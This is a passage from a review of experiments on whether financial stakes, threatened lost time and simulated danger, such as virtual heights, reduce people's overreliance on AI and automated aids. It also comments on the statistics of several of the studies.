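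The highlighted path reduced overreliance more (2.47 on the same scale, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36) than multiplying the bonus by fifty did. It let participants spot an error by looking for a line that crossed a wall, without solving the maze.

### Bonuses that depend on the whole session

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus on a more realistic task and did not find the same benefit. Their participants judged whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate, and could search the web. Some also had help from a separate fact-checking AI. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences about which this AI was least confident, where its verdicts were right 60.5 percent of the time. Participants in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent of them right.

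The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Unassisted participants were right 68.9 percent of the time with the bonus and 67.3 percent without it. Those who saw search results and selected evidence, but no verdict, scored 72.4 percent with the bonus and 73.3 percent without it.

The bonus did have some effect. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, which were also harder for people, unassisted participants were right 67.1 percent of the time with the bonus and 61.4 percent without it. Participants with a bonus also took longer. But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than people who worked alone for the same bonus. The bonus apparently made participants more careful, but not enough to overcome the influence of the AI's wrong verdicts.

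A participant who always agreed with the AI would score about 60 percent and probably miss the bonus, so the payment rule did not reward agreement. Its more likely weakness is the bonus threshold, which was well above the average score in every group. A participant who expects to score 65 percent would earn nothing extra by improving to 70 percent.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) varied the size of the bonus, the accuracy needed to earn it and the apparent seriousness of the task. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in X-ray-like images of creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Participants first practised on 20 images, 14 of which the AI diagnosed correctly, and saw the correct diagnoses. They then diagnosed 40 images without the AI, and the same 40 again, in a different order, with its recommendations, 28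 of which were correct.

After exclusions, 24 people remained in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 percent and disappear at 60 percent. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, but this bonus would shrink below 90 percent and disappear at 75 percent.

Suppose each bonus shrinks in a straight line and depends on the round with the AI. Someone who always agrees with the AI scores 70 percent, and so earns

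- low stakes: £1.50 × (70 − 60) ÷ (75 − 60) = £1.00
- high stakes: nothing, because 70 percent is below the 75 percent minimum.

Low-stakes participants who accepted all of the AI's correct advice needed to catch only 2 of its 12 errors to earn the full bonus. High-stakes participants who did the same needed to catch 3 to earn anything and 8 to earn the full bonus. Between those thresholds, each extra correct answer was worth 75 pence, compared with 25 pence under low stakes. The high-stakes group therefore had much more reason to look for errors.

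Participants in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, as Johnson had predicted, but were no more accurate. They also accepted a larger share of the AI's wrong diagnoses, which was Johnson's measure of overreliance (r = 0.27, a small to medium difference). Johnson had predicted that they would accept a smaller share. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

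A sample of 52 people is barely large enough to detect these differences. With that sample, an r of 0.27 is right at the usual threshold for significance. The difference in decision time, 0.44 standard deviations, would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.12 with groups of this size, although Johnson reports it as significant. The finding that higher stakes increase overreliance needs a larger replication before anyone builds on it.

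Johnson also writes in the abstract that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the detailed results suggest that extra time only failed to help them. Johnson looked at images on which a participant had been right in the first round and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by 3.09. In the high-stakes group, a further factor of 0.32 applied, so the odds were multiplied by about 0.99, which is almost no change on average.

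The money may not have caused the increase in overreliance. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and required invasive treatment, while the low-stakes group read that it was mild and the treatment low-risk. The high-stakes group also saw a warning on the screen. Someone who fears missing a deadly disease might accept the AI's false alarms more readily, whatever the bonus. The 90 percent target may also have seemed impossible, although people who had given up on it would probably have worked faster, not slower.

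The high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer was 5 out of 5 in both groups, with no significant difference (p = 0.69). Either the manipulation hardly changed how the task felt, or the scale's maximum was too low to show a difference. Everyone received £4.50, so no participant was actually at risk of losing the bonus.

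### A prize for the most accurate tenth

In the largest experiment on this question, pay had almost no effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Each participant saw ten tables and decided whether the AI's figure for each was right. Everyone received £1.95, and a random half also learned that the most accurate 10 percent would receive a further 75 pence.

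People who could win the bonus flagged slightly more of the AI's figures as wrong, including some correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter. They were no more accurate and did not accept meaningfully fewer of the AI's errors. The conclusion is the same in the abstract of the published version, also titled *Bias in the Loop*.

The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach. An average participant had a one in ten chance of winning 75 pence, so the expected bonus was 7.5 pence, or less than a penny per table. Participants spent about 50 seconds on each table. Someone who doubled both that time and their chance of winning would gain another 7.5 pence on average for about eight more minutes of work.

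Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best and that some errors were too hard to find. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which the AI had misspelled a number, and about 77 percent of those in which it had used a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In the checking rule, q is low for such errors, and a larger bonus does not give participants the knowledge they need to find them.

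Participants responded more clearly to a small but certain increase in effort than to the bonus, a remote chance of 75 pence that barely changed their behaviour. Those who had to type the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong flagged fewer figures and accepted more errors, although typing a number takes only a few seconds.

### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

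All of these bonuses reward a correct answer, whether the participant worked it out or copied it from the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that this encourages copying. In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or makes the effort to solve the problem. A self-interested person accepts when

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

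where accuracy is the chance of being right on that problem, the reward is the payment for a correct answer and the penalty is the deduction for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving a problem is worth 1.5 pence to the person. Since 1.5 ÷ 6 is 0.25, this person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is more than 25 percentage points higher. They make no mistake by their own standards, but an employer who wants correct answers loses by it.

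A larger reward narrows this gap. At 60 pence per correct answer, it is only 2.5 points, so the model agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues that higher pay should reduce overreliance. It never closes completely while solving the problem takes any effort, however. Holstein and colleagues therefore add a bonus that people earn only if they solve the problem themselves and get it right. The gap disappears when

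bonus = effort ÷ own accuracy

In the example, someone who is right half of the time would need a bonus of 3 pence.

To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. The AI was right on half of these images. Ten were about equally hard for people and the AI, ten favoured the AI, and ten favoured people. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose to accept the answer or solve the image on a separate screen. Each group of 60 had a different payment rule, with the same maximum of £1.80:

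| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted from the AI | Solved alone, AI's confidence below 50% | Solved alone, AI's confidence 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 6p | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p | 3p |

The researchers derived the fixed bonus from the time limit. They assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so a person who solved every image themselves would finish 15 and get half of them right. A person who accepted all of the AI's answers would finish all 30 and also get half right. Under ordinary pay, accepting everything would therefore earn 90 pence, and solving everything would earn 45 pence. With the fixed bonus, both strategies would earn 45 pence. The targeted bonus moves the extra money to images on which the AI is probably wrong.

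Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers. Participants on ordinary pay accepted 50.5 percent of them without trying to solve the image, compared with 13.0 percent under the fixed bonus and 19.9 percent under the targeted one. Some of those answers were right, so these figures measure reliance in general. The closest measure of overreliance is the acceptance rate on the ten images that favoured people over the AI, which fell from 22.1 percent to 15.4 and 13.1 percent, respectively.

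The bonuses also reduced acceptance on images where the AI was the better judge, from 73.4 percent under ordinary pay to 29.7 percent with the fixed bonus and 52.3 percent with the targeted one. Accuracy on these images still rose, partly because many people who chose to solve an image themselves then entered the AI's answer. This happened in 17.3 percent of cases under ordinary pay, 45.4 percent under the fixed bonus and 31.8 percent under the targeted one. Some must have reached the same answer on their own, but others told the researchers they had taken the extra step to collect the bonus.

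The fixed bonus was also more generous than intended. Participants who received it chose to solve most images and still completed about 27, far more than the 15 the researchers had allowed for, so solving paid much better than accepting.

Whether the targeted bonus improved decisions is less clear. Participants offered it were right on 65.3 percent of images, compared with 64.3 percent under ordinary pay and 63.2 percent under the fixed bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 would normally be far from significant. Their weighting appears to treat each participant as many independent observations. The fall in reliance is large enough that this problem does not cast doubt on it.

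The gain was bigger on images that favoured people, where accuracy rose from 49.9 percent under ordinary pay to 57.3 percent with the targeted bonus, though this difference too would be uncertain under an ordinary test. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and worked more slowly, completing 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 under ordinary pay. Multiplying these figures by the overall accuracy rates gives roughly 15.4 correct images per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it. The bonus might therefore suit an employer who needs a fixed number of cases done well better than one who wants as many correct cases as possible in a set time.

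### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In most of these tasks, people who doubted the AI still had to give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants leave a question unanswered. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions, so the language model almost always gave a wrong answer, and following its advice was nearly always overreliance.

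Their first two experiments had no stakes. People without the AI withheld 36 percent of their answers in one and 44 percent in the other, while people who could consult it withheld 6 and 3 percent. The next three experiments added money for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they withheld it. The table shows the averages without stakes and then with them:

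| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 812 | 843 | 853 |
| AI advice | On request | On request | Always shown |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | None needed |
| Answers withheld, with AI | 1% → 2% (not significant) | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Answers withheld, without AI | 17% → 21% (not significant) | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% (not significant) |
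| Correct answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |

In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment rule only at the start and asked participants after each question how confident they were. Stakes reduced requests for advice but did not significantly increase withheld answers. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the stakes, or that the confidence question encouraged them to guess. In Study 3, the researchers dropped that question and repeated the payment rule beside every film question. Stakes again reduced requests for advice, and this time also increased withheld answers, with and without the AI.

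Study 4 was the same except that the advice appeared automatically, as it does above the results of many search engines. Participants could no longer avoid it, but those with stakes still withheld more answers and got twice as many right. They must have rejected some of the advice after reading it.

The drop in requests for advice can't explain all of the improvement in Study 2, either. With stakes, people requested advice on half a question fewer on average and got about 0.4 more questions right. People without the AI got only about a third of the questions right, so answering another half a question on their own would have added less than 0.2 correct answers. The rest of the improvement probably came from people who read the advice and rejected it, or who looked up the answer elsewhere. The researchers did not record whether anyone did.

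Even with stakes, participants with the AI withheld far fewer answers than participants without it, and most of their answers were wrong. In Study 2, those with both the AI and stakes answered 17 percent of questions correctly and 81 percent incorrectly, and withheld answers to the other 2 percent. Under the payment rule, these rates mean an average loss of 6.4 cents per question, or about 38 cents over the six questions. People without the AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who withheld every answer would have lost nothing.

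This may have been a reasonable response to the money, given a false belief. With a 10-cent gain and a 10-cent loss, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong. Participants who had both the AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that number reflects the chance they gave themselves, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents per question. Pay increases L, but people who believe the aid is almost certainly right set p close to zero, and a modest L cannot offset that.

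Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback in the third experiment of a 2026 preprint on reasoning problems with an AI assistant. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents per item and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 percent in the other group. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as the more optimistic finding of the research, although participants with pay and feedback still followed more than half of the faulty advice.

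The same people received both the pay and the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered. The pay gave participants a reason to look for errors, and the feedback showed them that the advice contained some. Either could have doubled the rejection rate on its own, or both might be necessary. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one with only the pay and one with only the feedback.

### Which payment rules reduced overreliance

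The table sorts the experiments by how they paid. It leaves out Shaw and Nave's, in which pay came together with feedback.

| Study | Payment rule | What always agreeing with the AI would earn | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Per decision: 1 or 50 cents gained | About three quarters of the bonus | Fell with the larger bonus |
| Holstein and colleagues | Per decision: 3 to 9 pence gained, more for solving alone | Half of the maximum under ordinary pay, a quarter under the other rules | Fell with either bonus for solving |
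| Marcoccia and colleagues | Per decision: 10 cents gained or lost | A loss on nearly every question | Fell slightly |
| Jain and colleagues | Per session: hourly pay doubled at 80 percent accuracy | Probably nothing | No clear change |
| Johnson | Per session: £1.50 or £4.50, reduced for low accuracy | Two thirds of the small bonus, none of the large one | Rose with the larger bonus |
| Beck and colleagues | Per session: 75 pence for the most accurate tenth | Probably nothing | No clear change |

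The clearest difference is between payment per decision, which reduced the following of wrong advice in all three experiments that used it, and payment per session, which did so in none of three. This may be because payment per decision attaches a fixed loss to each error. In Vasconcelos's mazes, a participant who accepted a wrong exit lost 50 cents, regardless of the results on the other mazes. In Johnson's experiment, catching one more error was worth either 75 pence or nothing, depending on dozens of other answers that the participant could not yet score.

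The size of the payment does not explain the results. Ten cents a question changed behaviour in Marcoccia's experiments, while the chance to double an hour's pay did not reduce overreliance in Jain's. The effect probably depends on how much a single decision can change a person's expected earnings, and a large bonus at the end of a session may increase that amount very little.

The results also do not depend in any simple way on whether agreement already earns most of the money. Pay reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos's study even though participants could have earned about three quarters of their bonus by agreeing every time. One would expect pay to work worst under such rules, because checking adds little to earnings. Pay did not help under the rules used by Jain, by Beck and for Johnson's high-stakes group, where agreement earned little or nothing. Holstein's argument still applies when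 payment rules are compared within a single task, since participants there solved far more images once accepting paid less than solving.

The effects of gains and losses are hard to separate. Marcoccia and colleagues deducted money for wrong answers, and Johnson told participants that they could lose a bonus. Overreliance fell in one study and rose in the other, but neither study varied the gain or loss while keeping everything else the same.

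Dividing the experiments by whether they paid per decision or per session may be misleading, because the tasks also differed in how easily people could find an error. A path through a maze wall is much easier to notice than a misused accounting rule or a doubtful symptom in an invented disease, so people might have missed the accounting and diagnosis errors under any payment rule. No experiment in the table paid one group per decision and another per session for the same task, with the same average earnings.

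A trial that began in August 2026 varies the penalty for a wrong answer and keeps the reward for a correct one constant. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to have 400 people count objects in images, in three rounds of 30 tasks with a time limit on each. A correct answer earns 25 cents. A wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Participants have AI recommendations in one of the first two rounds and can bid for them in the third. The recommendations are right two thirds of the time.

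Someone who always follows the AI would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per task in the three groups, so always agreeing is profitable at every penalty. Correcting a wrong answer earns the reward and avoids the penalty, a total gain of 37.5 cents in the first group and 62.5 cents in the last. Under the checking rule, the last group should therefore check most. The time limit may prevent this if it is too short for participants to count the objects themselves.

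The researchers will record separately whether participants reveal a recommendation and whether they then use a button to enter it as their answer, so they can distinguish reading the advice from adopting it. Their main hypotheses are that people will attempt more tasks with the AI, and that a higher penalty will make them pay more for access to it, even though it is wrong a third of the time. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

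## Cover stories, lost time and simulated danger as forms of risk

A 10-cent bonus is a real stake, but it is nothing like the danger a pilot or convoy commander faces. Some researchers have instead tried to raise situational risk with a cover story, the threat of a longer session or a virtual drop. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review, found only limited research on how risk affects trust in automation.

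### Danger in a story

A cover story costs nothing and can include any danger. In an experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010), participants planning a route relied less on an automated aid when the story included driving hazards on the route. The checking rule predicts this if the hazards raised L, the loss from a wrong decision. But participants may also have thought that a route planner works badly when there are hazards. That would raise p, the chance that the aid is wrong, and would reduce reliance even if nothing were at stake.

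The same ambiguity affects *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, in which people judged imagined journeys in self-driving cars. They trusted the car less when the journey was riskier, for example on a fast expressway rather than slow local roads. In the statistical model, higher risk lowered trust by 1.65 points, while trust differed by 0.43 points between a car that worked and one whose technology failed. People may have trusted the car less on riskier journeys because a high-speed crash does more harm, but they may also have expected the car to make more mistakes on an expressway.

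Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, seemed to find the opposite effect. Their 40 participants chose a route for a military convoy. An automated map showed information about the routes, and a human adviser recommended one. The scenarios had a low, moderate or high potential for attack. When the risk was high, participants followed the human less often, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, they reported no difference in how far they intended to rely on each source.

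Some later writers took this as evidence that people turn to automation when they are in danger, but participants may have been rejecting unexplained advice that looked wrong. The human adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk scenario always recommended a route that went against the record of previous attacks, which was the only other information participants had. They might have rejected the same advice just as readily from a machine. The map displayed evidence and left the conclusion to the participant. Looking at evidence of this kind would count as verification in the flight task, so "increased reliance on the automation" could equally describe people who checked a dubious recommendation more carefully.

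Separating the effect of danger from the effect of bad advice would require keeping the recommendations and the evidence the same and varying only how much harm an attack would do. Lyons and Stokes instead varied how likely an attack was on the routes, which can change both the correct choice of route and how much that choice matters.

People in real danger sometimes have to choose between following a machine's instructions and a person's. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) cites the 2002 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller, who had told him to descend too.

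Pearson and colleagues had 126 students each do the convoy task once in an online survey. The map favoured the route with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby, and an intelligence officer recommended a different one in a 30-second video. Students who rated the situation as riskier trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but their trust in the map was unrelated to the risk they felt. This does not clearly contradict the earlier result, because Pearson and colleagues analysed trust ratings rather than the routes students chose, and they did not vary the risk. All the students read about the same danger, so the differences in felt risk came from the students themselves. Those who took the officer seriously may have found the scenario more alarming as a result.

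Participants can understand that the danger in a cover story is grave and still feel nothing, as may have happened with the life-threatening disease in Johnson's study.

### The threat of a longer session

Researchers can create a small but real risk by threatening to take more of participants' time. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a simulated flight task with an alarm system. They warned half of them that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra compensation, and gave the other half no such warning. Everyone used the alarm system at two levels of reliability, 90 and 60 percent. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly missed problems for others.

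The researchers used "compliance" to mean responding when the alarm sounds and "reliance" to mean only carrying on when it is silent. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, while misses affected reliance but not compliance.

They then used a mediation analysis to test whether trust explained these changes. For trust to be the explanation, false alarms must change how much people trust the system, and people who trust it less must behave differently even when its error rate is the same. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the part of the effect that passes through trust. Some of the effect of false alarms passed through aspects of trust, but only among participants who faced the threat of a longer session. Misses did not appear to affect behavior through trust in either group.

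This makes some sense. A person with nothing to lose can answer alarms out of habit, or in proportion to how often the alarms seem to be right, whatever their opinion of the system. Someone who could lose something by making a mistake has more reason to act on that opinion.

The questionnaire covered three aspects of trust: how well the system performs, how it works and why its designers built it. False alarms affected people's responses to alarms through their beliefs about why the system existed, and affected their behaviour when the system was silent through their beliefs about how it worked. Performance might have been expected to matter most, and according to Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), beliefs about performance do come first and shape the other two. But three aspects of trust, two behaviours and two risk groups allow twelve possible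 paths from false alarms to behaviour, and with about 44 people in each group, a few could stand out by chance. The researchers also did not assign people to trust the system, so even a clear path through trust is partly a correlation.

Sato and colleagues (2020) used a similar threat with 40 participants, who took part for class credit. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching four engine gauges, with an alarm system that reported faults and was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers told half of the participants that they would have to stay longer if they performed poorly, but did not carry out the threat. The threatened group felt more at risk, averaging 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the other group. Yet the threat had no overall effect on trust, on where people looked, or on how quickly and accurately they responded to the gauges.

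That is only weak evidence against an effect. Sato and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. For the threat, most of these were close to 1, meaning that both models fit about equally well. For trust in the system's performance, for example, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the threat had no effect. With usable data from 38 people, the experiment could not settle the question.

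The task also limited how much the threat could change participants' behavior. Whenever the alarm correctly reported a fault, participants had to find the faulty gauge and press its button, so they could not really accept the alarm unchecked. The alarm system never missed a fault, so nobody could make an omission error. A threat might well have more effect in a task where participants can rely on the automation without checking it.

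A longer session is also a penalty based on overall performance, and bonuses based on overall performance failed to reduce overreliance in the experiments by Jain, Johnson and Beck. Suppose a repeat would take an hour, worth £9 to the participant, and each extra mistake makes a repeat one percentage point more likely. A mistake then costs 9 pence on average. But participants who know only that they must not perform poorly can't work this out. They may feel uneasy throughout the session with no particular reason to check the next gauge.

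One effect on trust depended on the tracking task. When tracking required more correction, the unthreatened group rated the alarm system's performance lower (42.8 against 46.3) and the threatened group rated it higher (48.5 against 45.2). But participants did not find the harder version more demanding, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Sato and colleagues write in their discussion that the threatened group trusted the system more, but their analysis found slight evidence against an overall difference.

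### A ramp at half a metre and at 70 metres

Steffen Hoesterey and Linda Onnasch built a virtual reality task in which a mistake can lead to a fall, so that participants would feel physically threatened without being exposed to harm.

The participant wears a headset, walks around the laboratory, and plays an operator on another planet. Objects called information clouds travel up and down tall transparent masts and sometimes freeze. The operator arrives in a capsule about the size of a small lift, extends a ramp, walks out along it and resets the frozen cloud by hand. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damage the ramp unless the operator first coats it with the right alloy. The operator can test four readings, such as temperature and cosmic radiation, on a control panel to diagnose the condition. After a wrong diagnosis, the ramp begins to crack under the operator's feet. An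 operator who doesn't get back to the capsule in time falls for a second and a half, and the scene fades to white before they hit the ground.

The ramp is either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. The operator does the same work with the same aid and readings at both heights. In the checking rule, height should therefore raise L without changing the aid's error rate or the effort of a check, whereas the stories about hazardous roads did not isolate L in this way. The validation study, *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021), found that height had medium to large effects on both reported and objective signs of felt risk.

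Hoesterey and Onnasch then used the task to compare two kinds of aid in an experiment with 65 people. One aid reported only whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic. That left three possible conditions, and participants had to test at least two readings to find the right one. The other aid gave the full diagnosis and showed how to mix the alloy. Participants with this aid could skip the tests, although the researchers told everyone to verify the diagnosis for their own safety. A proper check took two readings if the aid reported a problem and all four if it did not. Participants also had to listen for their own number while a voice read out numbers, so checking competed with another task.

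Everyone completed 16 trials at each height, in alternating blocks of four. The researchers measured checking as the percentage of necessary readings that a participant tested. People with the partial diagnosis checked about the same amount at both heights, as they could hardly do the task otherwise. People with the full diagnosis checked less than they did, but the difference was smaller at 70 metres. The table gives the gaps between the two groups in standard deviations (d), and the average time per trial:

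| | 0.5 metres | 70 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in checking | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gap in decision time | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Time per trial, full diagnosis | 38.7 seconds | 42.6 seconds |
| Time per trial, partial diagnosis | 54.2 seconds | 55.9 seconds |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the partial diagnosis would have checked more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 75 percent of the time at half a metre and about 69 percent of the time at 70 metres. Hoesterey and Onnasch had predicted that the gap would disappear at height, but it did not. The narrowing was only just significant for checking and just missed significance for decision time (p = 0.051).

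As the session went on and the aid kept being right, people with the full diagnosis checked less and less at half a metre, but their checking declined far less at 70 metres. Their reported trust in the aid rose during the session and was the same at both heights. They were evidently willing to check an aid they trusted when the drop below them was larger, which is the right response under the checking rule if p stays the same and L goes up.

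The effect of height also appeared with another kind of aid. In *To (Dis)agree with Automation*, Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner (2023) used the same two heights and an aid that carried out actions itself. For some participants the aid acted unless they vetoed it, and for others it waited for their agreement. The researchers expected those with a veto to check more, because they would want good grounds for contradicting the aid. That difference did not appear, but participants monitored the automation significantly more at 70 metres.

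### Checks that found nothing

In the experiment with 65 people, the aid was right on every trial. All of the extra checks at 70 metres therefore confirmed what the aid had already reported, and height made no significant difference to how many diagnoses were correct. Nobody had the chance to make a commission error, so the experiment measured whether people checked the readings, but not how many would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. Pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered supporting cues that had never been there, so opening a reading does not guarantee that a person sees what it shows.

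An experiment with payoffs suggests that the extra checks can be useful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used money to set the risk of each decision and gave participants an aid that sometimes made mistakes. When the risk was higher, participants checked more and rejected more of the aid's wrong advice.

Three participants in the virtual reality experiment never checked the aid, and the researchers excluded them as outliers. They had ignored an explicit instruction, which is a reason to exclude them, but total reliance on an aid, 70 metres up, is the behaviour that worries people who study automation bias. All three probably had the full diagnosis, because people with the partial one had to test some readings to do the task properly. If so, including them would have reduced the average effect of height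 on that group's checking by about 8 percent, because 3 of 37 people would have shown no effect. Another volunteer could not take part because they met the criterion for a severe fear of heights, and one more stopped after first seeing the drop.

All participants also knew that the fall was virtual. Hoesterey and Onnasch reply that virtual heights provoke physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights, which earlier research supports. That shows people were afraid, but fear of a drop is not quite the same as concern about the consequences of an error. A frightened participant might test another reading just to put off stepping onto the ramp. The results from the group with the partial diagnosis make this less likely. These participants faced the same ramp and could have tested more readings than they needed, but at 70 metres they did not check more and their trials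 lasted only 1.7 seconds longer. They may have spent the extra time walking more carefully.

Another reason for caution is that every participant worked at both heights, much as participants in Vasconcelos's maze experiment earned both pay rates. The contrast may have drawn attention to the danger. Someone who only works at 70 metres might treat that height as normal.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, simulated a danger that came partly from the automation. Forty people sat in a driving simulator with a system that kept the car in its lane at a set speed, and they could watch YouTube videos on a tablet as long as they remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the edge of the lane, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well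 they drove, though everyone received the full amount. They took over the controls 3.3 times on average in the second drive, up from 1.3 in the first, and the share of time spent looking at the tablet fell from 42 to 27 percent.

Their trust also fell, from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7, whereas trust was the same at both heights in the virtual reality task. The swerves probably explain the difference, because a car that drifts towards the lane marking gives its driver good reason to think that p has risen. So the experiment shows that drivers respond sensibly to bad weather, poor automation and a threat to their pay combined, but it can't show how much of that response the stakes caused.

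The risky drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would only have hidden the effect, because people usually trust automation more as they gain experience with it. That is reasonable for trust, but participants may also have looked at the tablet less because they were tired of the videos. On a third drive, the car swerved strongly towards the middle lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust dropped by roughly a third after the first of these failures, then recovered once the car drove normally again. In the group that experienced the failures early, attention to the road rose and fell back in a similar way.

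### Fear that wears off

Participants' sense of risk faded during the virtual reality experiment, especially at 70 metres, although they still rated that height as riskier at the end. This happened quickly, since the 32 trials took only about 22 minutes with the full diagnosis and 29 with the partial one, judging by the average trial times.

*The psychology of escalating risk* describes other experiments with virtual heights, in which people (160 in the main experiment) had repeated chances to walk on a plank in mid-air. With repetition, their emotional responses weakened and they took more risks. Emotional responses weakened at very different rates from person to person, and those whose anxiety or excitement declined fastest tended to increase their risk-taking the most. People's initial anxiety did not predict how much their risk-taking increased.

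On that evidence, people in Hoesterey and Onnasch's task should have checked less at 70 metres as their fear faded. Checking did decline somewhat, but without the clear drop in the later blocks that appeared at half a metre. Perhaps the session ended too soon, or participants had formed a habit of checking at height that outlasted their fear. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect the protective effect of risk to weaken with longer exposure, and suggest testing the same people over several sessions because long periods in a headset are exhausting.

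Habituation is not necessarily a flaw in the simulation, because pilots and other operators get used to real danger too. A laboratory task in which fear never faded would be a poor model of their work. But someone who has fallen off a virtual ramp has learned that the fall is harmless and is right to stop fearing it, whereas an operator who relaxes after years without an accident could still lose as much as before.

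### Trust as a predictor of behaviour

Hoesterey returned to the relation between trust and behaviour in a dissertation, published under the spelling Hösterey. Its third study again used mediation models, this time to test whether trust explains the effect of a system's reliability on behaviour. Only one measure of trust, a single question, explained any of the effect, and only under risk. Chancey and Handley had found the same dependence on risk when the risk was lost time.

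The two studies found that trust matters under the same conditions, but they found this with different measures of trust. In Chancey and Handley's experiment, the effect appeared in separate parts of a questionnaire, while in the dissertation it appeared in a single question. If trust really guides behaviour once something is at stake, most reasonable measures of trust should show this.

Experiments without an added risk mostly fit the pattern. In a 2009 study by Bustamante, an automated system's tendency to err affected people's behaviour, but their reported trust did not explain the effect. Trust did not explain responses to alarms in Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant experiment either, but that result is harder to reconcile with the pattern because participants could earn up to €8 for good performance, arguably a larger stake than a somewhat longer session. Either a possible bonus does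 not make people feel vulnerable in the way a threat does, or the amount at stake does not determine whether trust predicts behaviour. No experiment appears to have compared a bonus, a threat of lost time and a virtual drop in the same task.

Hösterey concludes that trust ratings predict behaviour only when there is risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for watching what people do. Among the 65 people on the ramp, for example, ratings of the aid were the same at both heights, but checking differed.

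## Whether low-stakes experiments overstate or understate reliance

Students in a laboratory study followed about two thirds of an aid's wrong instructions. They had nothing to lose, so radiologists might follow fewer. But laboratory sessions also encourage checking in ways that hospitals do not, so radiologists might follow more. Or the stakes may hardly matter, because people with more to lose often try harder without becoming much more accurate.

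### Reasons to expect more checking at work

Under the checking rule, even a five-second check isn't worth making when a miss has no consequences. In several experiments that added a consequence, people checked more or made fewer errors. People with a full diagnosis from the aid kept up their checks better 70 metres above the ground than at half a metre. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for a maze instead of 1 cent, and students held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors in the flight task. If such modest consequences can change behaviour, the risk of losing a licence or a patient should change it more.

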